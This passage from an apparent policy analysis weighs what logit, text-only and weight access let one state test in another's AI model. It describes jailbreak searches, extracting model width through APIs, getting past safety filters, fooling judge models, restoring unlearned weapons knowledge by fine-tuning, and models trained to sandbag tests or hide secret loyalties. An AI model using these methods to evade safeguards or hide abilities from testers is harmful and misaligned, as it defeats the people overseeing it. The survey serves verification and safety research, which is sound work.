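| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Another team working at the same time had received no such request. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, examined a slightly later version of gpt-3.5-turbo. They measured a rank between 4,600 and 4,650 but guessed that the model's true width was 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two and faulty readings can only raise the measured rank. From that width, they guessed that the model uses about 7 billion weights for each token.

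OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, OpenAI's logit bias stopped affecting the returned log-probabilities, which also disabled two earlier jailbreak searches that relied on that effect. A verifier could lose tools in the same way whenever State B restricts its interface to prevent model theft, even if State B does not intend to weaken the test.

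How much State B should mind is debatable. In a model shaped like Llama 7B, the final layer holds about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to reach the layers behind it, though they invited others to look for one. Losing this layer seems minor compared with losing all the weights. But OpenAI asked for its models' widths to stay unpublished, and a state would presumably be at least as cautious about a military rival as OpenAI was about its competitors.

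### Partial offers

State B can offer something between full logits and plain text. The offers differ a good deal in what they leave possible.

| State B's offer | Left for the verifier | Left for a thief |
|---|---|---|
| All logits for every input | Random search towards any token | The width, after slightly more than *d* queries, and then the final layer up to mixing |
| Top five scores with a logit bias | The same search | The same secrets, at about 25,000 queries per full set of logits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens |
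| A logit bias but no scores | Indirect readings, at about ten queries each | The same secrets, at about 15 times as many queries |
| Top 20 scores, no logit bias | Random search, if the target word reaches the top 20 | No method known in 2024 for rebuilding the full logits |
| Scores for a short list of agreed tokens | Random search towards those tokens | No way to find the width by rank, if the list is shorter than *d* |

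The third offer would let an attacker recover information about the scores, even though State B might think it had hidden them. The attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, and the bias needed shows how far the token's score was below the top score.

The short list looks like the best compromise of the five. State A's random search follows one token at a time, and the scores for 20 tokens form a matrix whose rank cannot exceed 20, so State A would learn only that the model's width is at least 20. However, if State B knows the list, it could train its model to begin forbidden answers with a word that isn't on it. Andriushchenko and colleagues also had to switch to a new target word when they changed their prompt against R2D2. State A would therefore need the right to choose and replace its tokens during the test, with a limit on the total number of different tokens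 it may ask about. The limit has to cover the whole test, because State A could otherwise repeat the same inputs with new lists and combine the results.

Rounding the scores would hinder both the search for attacks and theft of the model. If the server rounds log-probabilities to the nearest 0.1, State A can still see a probability double (a change of 0.69), but it misses many improvements of a few per cent, which a random search may depend on accumulating. For a thief, rounding adds small errors that make the rank harder to determine. It is unclear how much protection this gives. Carlini and colleagues found that storing a model's weights at lower precision did not stop their attack, and that adding noise to the logits made the recovered layer less accurate, but neither experiment rounded the outputs. State B would also have to withdraw the logit bias. Otherwise, State A could raise the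 bias in tiny steps until the rounded score changed, and use that point to calculate the exact score.

If the server doesn't return full logits, a cap on queries separates safety testing from theft of the model's width better than rounding the scores does. Finding a width *d* of 4,096 from five scores per query and a logit bias takes about *d*²/4, or 4.2 million, queries. Testing 50 requests by random search, at 10,000 rounds each, takes 500,000. A cap of one million would allow the test and prevent the theft. The gap widens for larger models, because doubling the width quadruples the queries needed to find it. The cap should count scores rather than queries, since one query can return scores for many generated tokens. With full logits, finding the width takes little more than 4,096 queries, so any cap low enough to prevent the theft would also prevent the test.

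Carlini and colleagues were doubtful about rate limits for commercial services, because a thief can open many accounts and the company would have to track every customer's queries. These objections mostly don't apply when a single known verifier uses a dedicated interface, unless the public can also get token scores from the same model.

Scores can also reveal what is in the input. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to three open models and asked for a one-word answer on whether a certain object was present. From the scores for "yes" and "no" they could tell little beyond what affected the answer, such as blur. With more scores they could also predict the object's material and size, and to some degree what else was in the picture, none of which the question mentioned. State A gains nothing by decoding probes it wrote itself, but State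 B's server may add hidden instructions or documents to each probe, and those could leak in the same way. Fedzechkina and colleagues note that many commercial services already show 20 scores.

Without full logits, State A would lose a useful way to check that State B had not replaced the model between visits. Every model has its own **W**, so the set of logit lists it can produce works as a signature. Finlayson and colleagues could tell apart versions of one small model, saved at different points in its training, from their signatures. State A could record the signature at its first visit and compare it at the next. This would not prove the model was unchanged, since State B could keep **W** and retrain the rest of the model, or pad the final layer with false dimensions, as Carlini and colleagues did to make a model look wider than it was. It would still catch a careless substitution. The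 data needed for the signature also reveals the model's width, so State B can't allow this check and keep the width secret.

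## Attacks that need only text

If State B returns only text, State A can't see whether a failed probe came close. Suppose one probe in a thousand gets past the model's refusals. A yes-or-no result carries at most one bit of information, and only when success and failure are equally likely. If the probability of success is *p*, the information in each result is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*).

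If an attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.001, learning whether it succeeded gives State A about 0.011 bits of information on average, because almost every reply is the refusal State A expected. Nasr and colleagues observe that a success-or-failure score essentially turns the attack into a random search.

Many text-only attacks therefore use a second language model, the *judge model*, to grade each reply. The one used by Nasr and colleagues gives scores from 1 to 10, so State A can build on a probe that scored 4 rather than one that scored 1, even though both failed. The judge can run on State A's machines, so State B doesn't have to grant any extra access. But its score is only another model's assessment of what the target wrote, which makes it less direct than a log-probability measured from the target itself.

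### Rewriting and branching

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR, the best-known attack of this kind, which uses two chat models and a judge. An attacker model receives the forbidden goal and writes a prompt. The target replies, and the judge decides whether the reply breaks the rules. If it doesn't, the attacker model reads the prompt, the reply and the verdict, writes an assessment of what to improve, and tries again. The judge returns only yes or no, so the attacker model has to work out from the reply how to improve the prompt.

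Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations for each request, each with three rounds, for a maximum of 90 queries. On 100 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded 88% of the time against Vicuna-13B, 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Llama-2-7B and never against Claude 2.1. The "twenty queries" in the paper's title describes only the requests on which PAIR succeeded. On GPT-4, these took about 24 queries on average, but each failure used all 90, so PAIR used about 120 queries per success.

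*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis et al., 2023) turned PAIR's single line of revisions into a tree. In its method, TAP, an attacker model writes four variants of each prompt kept from the previous round. A judge model discards any variant that no longer asks for the forbidden information, since an answer to a different question is useless. The rest go to the target, and the judge scores the replies from 1 to 10. The ten best prompts are kept for the next round, and the process runs for up to ten rounds.

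The table gives their results for both methods on 50 requests. For the last column, Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, screened the target's replies. All the targets date from 2024 or earlier.

| Target | PAIR (mean queries) | TAP (mean queries) | TAP with Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% (40) | 90% (29) | 84% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% (47) | 84% (23) | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 78% (40) | 94% (16) | 96% |
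| Claude 3 Opus | 24% (55) | 60% (116) | 44% |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% (60) | 4% (66) | 0% |

GPT-4 both guided these searches and judged whether they had succeeded, which could have inflated the reported success rates, but the researchers got similar results when they graded the answers themselves. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP's success rate fell from 84% to 48% without branching. Without the off-topic check, it fell to 72% and the number of queries more than doubled. That check runs entirely on the attacker's side, so a verifier with a tight query cap can run it on its own computers to avoid wasting queries.

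The last row shows the risk of certifying a model from text alone. Llama-2-Chat-7B appears almost unbreakable there, but random search on token scores broke it on every request.

### Evolving prompts and training attackers

Nasr and colleagues also built an evolutionary search. It stores earlier attempts in a database, sorts them into categories by length and diversity, and keeps the best one in each, which stops one successful style from crowding out the others. In each round, a language model called the mutator takes a selection of past attempts with their scores and comments and writes eight new attempts.

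In 2025 tests with a limit of 800 queries, the search succeeded on every prompt-injection task against Gemini 2.5 Pro without added defences, taking a median of 13 queries. It succeeded on 75% of tasks against GPT-5 Mini, where successful attacks took a median of 58. Most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would help more than one long run. Software can check whether a prompt injection worked from the agent's actions, so these tasks are easier to grade than requests for weapons advice.

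None of these methods changes the attacker model itself. Reinforcement learning does, by adjusting the attacker's weights so that successful kinds of attempt become more likely. In a common version, the attacker makes a group of attempts at one request, and the training compares each attempt's reward *r<sub>i</sub>* with the rest of the group:

*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − group mean) / group standard deviation

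If one attempt in 32 succeeds and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the success gets a value of about +5.6 and each failure about −0.2, so training strongly favours whatever the successful attempt did. If all 32 fail, every reward equals the mean and the attacker learns nothing. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) addresses this by training the attacker on easier targets until it occasionally succeeds against the next target. State A could do this training at home on open models before using any of its query allowance.

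Some of these attackers need more than text. Against two defences meant to stop harmful answers, Nasr and colleagues included the perplexity of a target answer in the reward, which requires score access. Their figure of 160 exchanges per sample therefore comes from an attack that used scores as well as text.

Results for trained attackers vary widely. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), training raised an attacker's success rate on unseen, very difficult tasks from 1.7% to 67% and cut the expected number of attempts before the first success from 52.3 to 1.3. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports a rise from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal used in training, but only from 21% to 29% on new kinds. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) tested its attacker on three target models and had two judges grade the results separately. Only one of the judges, Llama Guard 4, had been used in training.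 The attacker did better than PAIR in four of the six comparisons. But on GPT-5.4-mini with Llama Guard as judge, PAIR did better despite being three years old, leaving the model with 77.6% accuracy, compared with 92.6% under the trained attacker.

Trained attackers do better on familiar goals than on new ones, which suggests that they are strongest when the task resembles what they practised on. A verifier that has practised on a similar model and similar requests may need very few probes during the test itself. If State B's model is unlike any that State A has, the agreement would also have to allow enough queries for training.

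### Repeated sampling and human testers

The simplest text-only method sends the same request many times, often with small random changes to the characters, and keeps any harmful reply. It isn't adaptive, because no attempt depends on the result of an earlier one, but it is good at finding rare failures. If the model complies with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *N* independent attempts is

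1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

At *p* = 0.1%, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of finding a failure, and ten thousand make it almost certain.

The same formula applies to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, ten thousand attempts will produce about ten false alarms per request, and a perfectly safe model will seem to fail on almost every request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels, using up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, repeated sampling looked like the strongest attack until the researchers corrected for the judge's errors, which made it the weakest. They advise collecting several flagged replies to a request before concluding that the model failed on it.

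Human testers can read a refusal and see what to try next, so they don't need a judge model to guide them. They also did better overall than the evolutionary search in a contest run by Nasr and colleagues. But human testing takes a lot of labor. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes a public challenge against an earlier version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that screen conversations with its Claude models. Competing for a prize of up to $15,000, participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Four of them got harmful answers to the eight target questions, and only one found a fully universal method. A team of twenty working eight-hour days would need more than a month of working days to match those hours.

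### When the judge is wrong

A judge's errors do damage twice, as *ATTCK-R* (2026) explains. They send the attacker in the wrong direction during the search, and they distort the success rate reported afterwards. If α is the share of harmless replies that the judge flags and β is the share of harmful replies that it misses, then

observed rate = (1 − β) × true rate + α × (1 − true rate).

The judge in that paper flagged 15 of 157 replies that people had labelled harmless and missed 18 of 122 that they had labelled harmful, so α is about 9.6% and β about 14.8%. These rates are fairly good by the standards of the field. But if State B's model actually complied with 1% of requests, State A's software would report 10.3%, and more than nine in ten of the reported violations would be false.

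*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged replies that are harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses the same correction. The correction works badly for a well-defended model, because precision falls when harmful replies are rare. In the labelled sample from *ATTCK-R*, precision was 87%, so the correction would only reduce the 10.3% to 9.0%, while the true rate is 1%. People will have to read the flagged replies if one state intends to use the result in a claim against another.

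Error rates measured on one model may not hold for the next. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected 6,642 replies that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, human labellers agreed that only 1,437 of them were harmful, although the percentages printed beside the counts are swapped. Four other judges, tested on an evenly balanced selection of these replies, did little better than chance. That overstates how often judges would err across a whole test, because the sample left out the plain refusals that they mostly get right. It would still weaken State A's accusations, which would rest on flagged replies. Using several judges at once didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes gave the same wrong answer.

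Chao and colleagues had to weigh false alarms against missed violations when they picked a judge for PAIR. GPT-4 agreed with human experts most often, but it flagged 16% of harmless replies. They chose Llama Guard, which flagged only 7% of harmless replies but missed 47% of real violations. State A could use a sensitive judge to guide the search, so that it doesn't discard promising probes, and leave the final verdict to a stricter judge or to people.

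An attacker model can also learn to get high scores from the judge without breaking the target. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker had to make a model print a chosen term. It found that repeating a string many times made the model likely to echo it, which earned a high score without testing the defence. However, *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* found no significant cases of this and credits its detailed prompts and varied grading instructions.

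State B could exploit the judge too. When Gao put one sentence of refusal before harmful text, three small chat models acting as judges changed their verdict in 39% to 88% of cases. If State B trained its model to apologise before every answer, such a judge might pass it even if it still helped with weapons. The added refusal almost never changed the verdict of a dedicated classifier, but a gradient attack on the classifier's public weights reversed 21 of 30 correct verdicts. Stronger judges may well be harder to fool. Even so, State A has good reason to keep its judge secret and to avoid one whose weights State B can download.

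### Answers, reasoning and filter verdicts

A refusal that State A receives may come from the model or from a *safety filter*. Many developers place this separate classifier before or after the model to block requests or answers that it classifies as dangerous. If State B sends back the same refusal in both cases, State A may spend days rewording a request that the model itself would have answered. "Text" can therefore mean three signals, which State B could grant or withhold separately.

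| Signal | What it tells State A | Why State B might withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | What an ordinary user would receive | It can't, if there is to be a test at all |
| Reasoning trace, the text a model writes before it answers | Why the model refused, and how close it came to helping | It speeds up attacks, and a rival could train its own model on it |
| Filter verdict | Whether the filter stopped the probe | It helps an attacker find a way round the filter |

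A reasoning trace can reveal much of what a bare refusal hides about which prompts are closer to succeeding. Two probes may get identical refusals even though the traces show that the model rejected one request at once and considered helping with the other. This fits Kaneko and Baldwin's finding that written reasoning saved attackers even more queries than logits did. For at least four of their seven models, though, the researchers had prompted the model to write out its reasoning, and that text may differ from the traces that newer models produce by default. State B could also return a summarized or edited trace, and State A would have trouble detecting the change.

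A filter's verdict, a single yes or no, can be enough for an attack, as Davies and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, showed in late 2025. Their automated attack used only whether each query had triggered the filter. It got past the filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5 after about 660,000 queries, for $330, and past the input filter on GPT-5 after about 800,000, for $210. The attack took months to develop, and the researchers relied on a separate method, found by people, to overcome the models' own refusals. A filter that also reports its confidence gives the attacker more information, equivalent to score access to the filter.

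Whether the filter should be running depends on what State B has claimed. If it claims that no user of its service can get help with weapons, State A should attack the whole service and count only final answers. If the claim is about the model, the filter has to be off, because a thief who took the weights wouldn't have to run it.

### Query caps and account bans

A cap of a thousand queries a day would stretch the attack on Claude's filters to almost two years, and a very tight cap can make any model look safe. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) gave a simple automated attacker five queries for each of ten prompt-injection cases, and the attacker failed every time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The paper concludes only that this simple attacker found nothing within five queries per case. Five is also fewer than the median of 13 queries that the evolutionary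 search needed against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Ordinary accounts may not last long enough for a serious test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because companies often suspended accounts that sent harmful queries. Davies and colleagues used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and they expect that the companies would have closed normal accounts after repeated flags. State A would need the same exemption in writing.

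State B could object that the exemption switches off a real defence, so a break that took 660,000 queries shows little about what a criminal with one account could do. Davies and colleagues recommend that developers watch for suspicious patterns across many queries, because their attack sets off a great many flags before it succeeds. The objection is fair for a lone criminal, but it is much weaker for a state that can spread its queries over thousands of accounts, and it does not hold at all for someone who has stolen the weights. State A should report how many flags each break set off, so that both sides can judge whether monitoring would have stopped it. The same monitoring lets State B watch State A's search as it happens, unless the hosting arrangement prevents it.

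## What deeper access adds to the strength of a test

A verifier with weight access can run every attack that a text-only verifier can, because it can send the same prompts and ignore everything except the answers. Let *S*(text) be the highest attack success rate that any text-only attack could reach on a given model, and define *S*(scores) and *S*(weights) in the same way. Then

*S*(text) ≤ *S*(scores) ≤ *S*(weights).

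In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues list the techniques an auditor can use at each level of access, and every technique that needs only queries remains available as access deepens. The rule assumes that State A keeps the shallower access when it gets the deeper. If State A can examine the weights in a sealed room but can't send prompts to State B's public service, it can't attack the filters around the model and might miss flaws that a text-only tester would find.

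The order holds under a fixed budget too, since State A could always spend the whole budget on prompts. But a test measures the attacks that the testers chose without knowing which would work, not the best possible attack, so extra access can make the measured result worse. Suppose a hundred hours of prompting would find a certain flaw 60% of the time, and a hundred hours of gradient attacks would find it 30% of the time. With a hundred hours, a text-only team that spends them all on prompting finds the flaw 60% of the time. A team with the weights that divides its hours equally between the two methods finds it only 1 − √(0.4 × 0.7) ≈ 47% of the time, if each method's chance per hour is constant and independent of the other's.

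### Twelve defences

Much of the evidence on how far testers can get without the weights comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, the October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues. They used four families of attack: gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human testers. For each of the twelve defences, they picked the attack they expected to work best. The table gives the results of the automated attacks and the signal each one used.

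| Defence | Attack | Signal from the target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching (extra instructions in the prompt) | Search | Text | Above 95% |
| RPO (a safety prompt tuned by gradients) | Reinforcement learning | Text and scores | 98% |
| RPO | Gradients | Gradients | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ (extra training) | Reinforcement learning | Scores, with text | 100% |
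| MetaSecAlign (extra training) | Search | Text | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor (filters) | Search | Text and the filter's confidence | 90% to 94% |
| PIGuard (filter) | Search | Text and the filter's confidence | 71% |
| Data Sentinel (a hidden check on the input) | Reinforcement learning | Text and scores | Above 80% |
| MELON (a hidden second run) | Search | Text | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

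The attack success rates first reported for most of these defences were near zero. MetaSecAlign's designers, for example, had measured 2% with a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure, so they warn that the figures in different rows aren't comparable. For Data Sentinel, the figure is the model's accuracy on the task that the attacker substituted for the real one.

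The two results for RPO are a poor comparison between gradients and shallower access, because the reinforcement-learning attacker received token scores as well as text, and Nasr and colleagues had also given it the method section of the paper that introduced the defence. RPO was the only defence on which they tried gradients, so their judgement that gradient attacks on language models are still unreliable draws mainly on wider experience with such attacks, which are slow and need a lot of tuning. Token scores didn't always help either. Nasr and colleagues found log-probabilities useless for guiding their search attack, although random search depends on them.

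The study does establish that testers could break nearly all these defences without the weights. Success depended on the target model more than the table shows. With GPT-5 Mini in place of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded on only 47% of tasks under Spotlighting and 49% under PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe that more parallel runs would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't show it.

The human testers were more than 500 entrants in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. The entrants and the search attack both tried the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on each combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries. This result compares one run of the search with the combined efforts of up to several hundred people. Only three entrants attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did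 worse than the search. The entrants could also watch the agent's reasoning and its use of tools, so they had more than text-only access as defined here.

Individual attempts mostly failed. In the challenge against MELON, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any model. The 100% figure is therefore evidence for the value of many attempts by varied people, and State A's test would lose some strength under any hosting arrangement that admitted its software but not its staff.

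### Knowing the defence

MELON is a defense against prompt injection. It runs an AI agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the action probably came from the material it read and not from the user, so MELON raises an alarm. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time against a version built on Llama-3.3-70B when the attacker had no information about how MELON works. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker the MELON paper and its implementation, it soon wrote injections that made the agent act differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

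State A could get an improvement of that kind from a document, with no change in what the model returns. The 19 points come from one defence on one model, so they may not carry over to others. But security researchers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an attacker knows how a system works, because a design is hard to keep secret for long. If State B's safeguard works only while nobody knows about it, one defector could undo it.

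Casper and colleagues call access to such material "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, code and the developer's own test results. They note that a developer may have needed weeks or months to find settings that fine-tune its model properly, and an auditor who starts from those settings doesn't have to repeat the work. Without them, a verifier with a week on site might not be able to run a fine-tuning test.

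An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that data can matter more than tools. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. According to the summary in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without the data failed.

Sharing documents is risky for State B. Charnock and colleagues note that competitors could copy the design choices in them and adversaries could exploit the weaknesses. State A can't take the documents on trust either, because a false description of the defence might mislead its testers for the whole visit.

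### The case for the weights

Casper and colleagues argued for weight access in early 2024. They surveyed existing experiments and ran none themselves. Some steps of their argument have held up better than others.

One argument for deeper access starts from the number of possible inputs, which is far too large to search. A text-only auditor has to guess which inputs matter and will tend to miss failures such as *backdoors*, planted behaviours that appear only in response to a secret cue. An auditor with the weights can't try every input either, so the argument holds only if the weights give much better guidance about where to look.

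Access to gradients clearly strengthens tests of image classifiers. For language models, Casper and colleagues concede that gradients are harder to use and that some text-only methods are competitive, including prompts written by people. They also cite the success of gradient attacks transferred from open models to GPT-4 and Claude 2, but this is weak evidence because Claude 2 resisted nearly all of these attacks and recent commercial models have mostly done the same. Still, gradient searches find strings of apparent nonsense that a person or a chat model would hardly ever write, so a tester who also uses gradients covers failures that prompting alone would probably miss.

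Some failures may be easier to trigger by changing a model's activations than by finding the right prompt, so a model that withstands such changes should also be harder to break with prompts. In 2024, the evidence for this came mostly from image models.

Casper and colleagues also hope that internal access could show that a problem is *absent*, which no number of prompts can do. Their example is a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be adapting to that claim. This would be valuable evidence, but it is difficult to prove that no classifier could succeed, and Casper and colleagues accept that the methods are immature.

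Finally, they argue that fine-tuning can bring back abilities that a developer has suppressed. This part of the case now has the best experimental support.

### Changing the model instead of the prompt

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks through the input with *tampering*, which means changing the activations or the weights. Stephen Casper also led the 2024 survey and co-wrote the paper by Charnock and colleagues, so the three works aren't independent endorsements of deeper access.

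Che and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and applied eight methods of *unlearning*, or training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case biology that could help someone make weapons. They saved each method's model at eight points in training and added one public model, for a total of 65. They tried five input attacks and six kinds of tampering on each model, then measured the result with a multiple-choice biology test on which guessing scores about 25%. The table shows five of the eight methods, using the most successful version of each.

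| Unlearning method | Test score before attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| PullBack and Project | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| Representation Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

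In tests of only its inputs and outputs, the model with Representation Rerouting appeared to have lost almost all of the knowledge, but a short fine-tuning run restored most of it. The fine-tuning runs used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points.

Although the examples came from biology papers, the model more likely recovered earlier knowledge than learned it from them. The 128 passages could hardly have taught it so much, and its scores stopped rising at about the original model's level.

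Tamper Attack Resistance did hold up, but the defended model scored 0.12 out of 1 on a test of conversation, against 0.78 for the original. The defence is unimpressive because it left the model almost useless. *TamperBench* (2026), a later testing toolkit, measures general ability alongside harmful behaviour, which would reveal a defence that works by damaging the model.

The large gain in this comparison came from permission to *change* the model. Three of the five input attacks already used more than text-only access, two of them using gradients and one using token scores. Even testers who could see gradients recovered little of the missing knowledge when they had to deliver the attack as text. State A could therefore win the right to compute gradients and still lack the most useful part of weight access.

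The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues then tested a private input attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team hadn't seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60. Stronger prompting might narrow the gap further. Each input attack also had to find one addition to the input that worked on every question, which is harder than attacking a single question. All the models descend from one small model, so larger ones may behave differently.

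These results would let State A use fine-tuning as a pessimistic estimate of what prompts could achieve. If State B's model withstood serious fine-tuning, prompts would probably fail too. But if fine-tuning succeeded, prompts might still do much worse. Fine-tuning brought the Representation Rerouting model to 66%, while the best prompt attack reached only 28%. Che and colleagues found that adding tampering results to input results improved their predictions of a model's worst case, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. In a parallel experiment on nine models with different refusal training, fine-tuning again tended to do more than prompts, but nine models were too few to show whether one result predicted the other.

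### Hidden abilities and planted behaviour

A state could also train the model to fail tests on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. This would be worse than leaving a dangerous ability half removed. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, two of which hid their ability unless the input contained a secret trigger. A second team had to identify those two.

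At first, the testers could prompt the models, read transcripts and examine activations, but couldn't train anything or use gradients. After 160 hours they had classified one of the five models correctly. The only model they called fit for deployment was a sandbagger. Its makers had trained it to reproduce a weaker model's full token probabilities, so it would probably have looked convincingly like a weaker model to State A under score access. The activation detectors pointed towards deception in this model, but they also raised false alarms on others, and the testers didn't trust them.

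The testers then got another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune. Fine-tuning on one correct worked example restored the missed sandbagger's full performance, and they identified it. Their overall result was still only two out of five. They had correctly suspected the other sandbagger in the first round, but deeper access with too little time to use it led them to change their minds. They did not get to fine-tune it on the one task where it was hiding its ability, which later analysis showed would probably have exposed it.

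Fine-tuning also improved some honest models, which made them look as if they had been hiding abilities. It reliably restored hidden abilities only when the worked example came from the tested task. Training on other tasks, or training the model not to refuse, didn't restore them. In a weapons test, State A would have to show State B's model a correct solution to a dangerous problem, and it might not want State B to see that solution.

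The contest had few models and only one team of testers. Its simple triggers may have made the hidden abilities easier to restore than they would be in a model that sandbags for its own reasons. The rules also made the testers' task easier by barring the other team from training its models to defeat activation detectors, a restriction State B would not face.

For planted behaviour, deeper access has so far added less. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times, submitting ten guesses per run. With ordinary chat, its guesses included the right answer 35.5% of the time. With the best tools, which had a helper model write many varied prompts, the success rate was between 52% and 58%.

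Tools that read or changed activations did worse than that. They raised the average from about 40% to 47% on the easier models, but made little difference or did harm on harder ones. A tool meant to push the model towards honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often neglected a tool or failed to recognise the evidence it produced. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a more capable agent might gain more from the same tools. None of the tools in the comparison fine-tuned the model.

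The best prompting tools also needed more than a chat window. They let the agent write the opening of the model's answer, generate the user's side of a conversation, or bypass the chat format. An agreement on text-only access should therefore specify what State A may send as well as what it may see.

These experiments measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Nasr and colleagues tested whether an outsider could get past a defence, and found that the attackers' skill, their numbers and their knowledge of the design mattered more than access to the weights. Che and colleagues tested whether an ability was still in the weights. Fine-tuning revealed it, while prompts mostly did not. For questions about users, text-only results have an advantage over results from a fine-tuned model, which State B never deployed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out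 that text-only results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice.

Casper and colleagues claim that testers with access to a model's weights find more problems, even in a system that outsiders can only prompt. Nasr and colleagues report results that give reason to doubt this for gradients, but they tried gradients on only one defence. Nobody has settled the question for the strongest commercial models, whose weights independent researchers can't use.

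### What a failed attack is worth

A successful attack proves a flaw at any level of access, but a failed one is evidence of safety only to the extent that it would have found a flaw if there had been one. Let *q* be the probability, before the test, that the model has a flaw, and *d* the probability that the test finds an existing flaw. If the test never gives a false alarm, then after a failed attack

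*P*(flaw) = *q*(1 − *d*) / [*q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)].

If State A begins at 50%, a weak attack with *d* = 10% leaves it at 47%, while one with *d* = 95% leaves it at 5%.

The competition gives a rare estimate of *d*. People broke all 29 systems, so every one had a flaw, and the automated search found flaws in 20 of them, which puts *d* at 69%. At that rate, a failed search would lower State A's estimate of the chance that a system has a flaw from 50% to about 24%. If State A had relied on the search alone, it would have passed nine systems that people could break.

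State A won't know *d* for State B's model, because it can't count the flaws it missed. It could estimate *d* beforehand by having one team hide flaws in its own models and another team look for them under the access that the agreement allows, much as Taylor and Sheshadri and their colleagues did. The estimate would probably be too high, since State B may hide things in ways that State A's engineers didn't think of, but it would still be better than an unexplained statement that the model passed. State A could also run the exercise with and without gradients or fine-tuning to learn how much each raises *d* before it offers anything in return for that access.

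### Claims and the access they require

Charnock and colleagues suggest matching access to how far a model has advanced. Text may be enough for a minor update, while a significant jump in ability calls for some internal access and a step change calls for full access. That suits a company or regulator with many releases to review. Between rival states, the wording of the claim seems a better guide to how much access is needed, because even a minor update could restore knowledge that State B had promised to remove.

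| State B's claim | Least access that could test it | What a failed attack leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Users of our service can't get help with weapons | Text-only access to the whole service, with its filters on | Whether more skilled or patient attackers would succeed |
| The model refuses even without filters | Text-only access with the filters off | The same, though scores would make the search more thorough |
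| No typed input can overcome the refusals | Text-only access to refute it, weight access to give it much support | Inputs that neither prompting nor gradients found |
| The model doesn't have the knowledge | Weight access, including fine-tuning | Whether more data or training would restore it |
| The model isn't hiding abilities during tests | Fine-tuning on the tested task, with an honest model for comparison | Tasks for which State A has no worked example |
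| The model has no secret loyalties | Text-only access with control over the start of the answer, preferably with training data | A great deal, since the best tools miss over 40% of planted behaviours |
| A thief couldn't make the model dangerous | Weight access, including fine-tuning | What a thief with more time and money could do |
| We left weapons research out of the training data | The data and training records, since the model alone can't settle it | Whether the records are complete |

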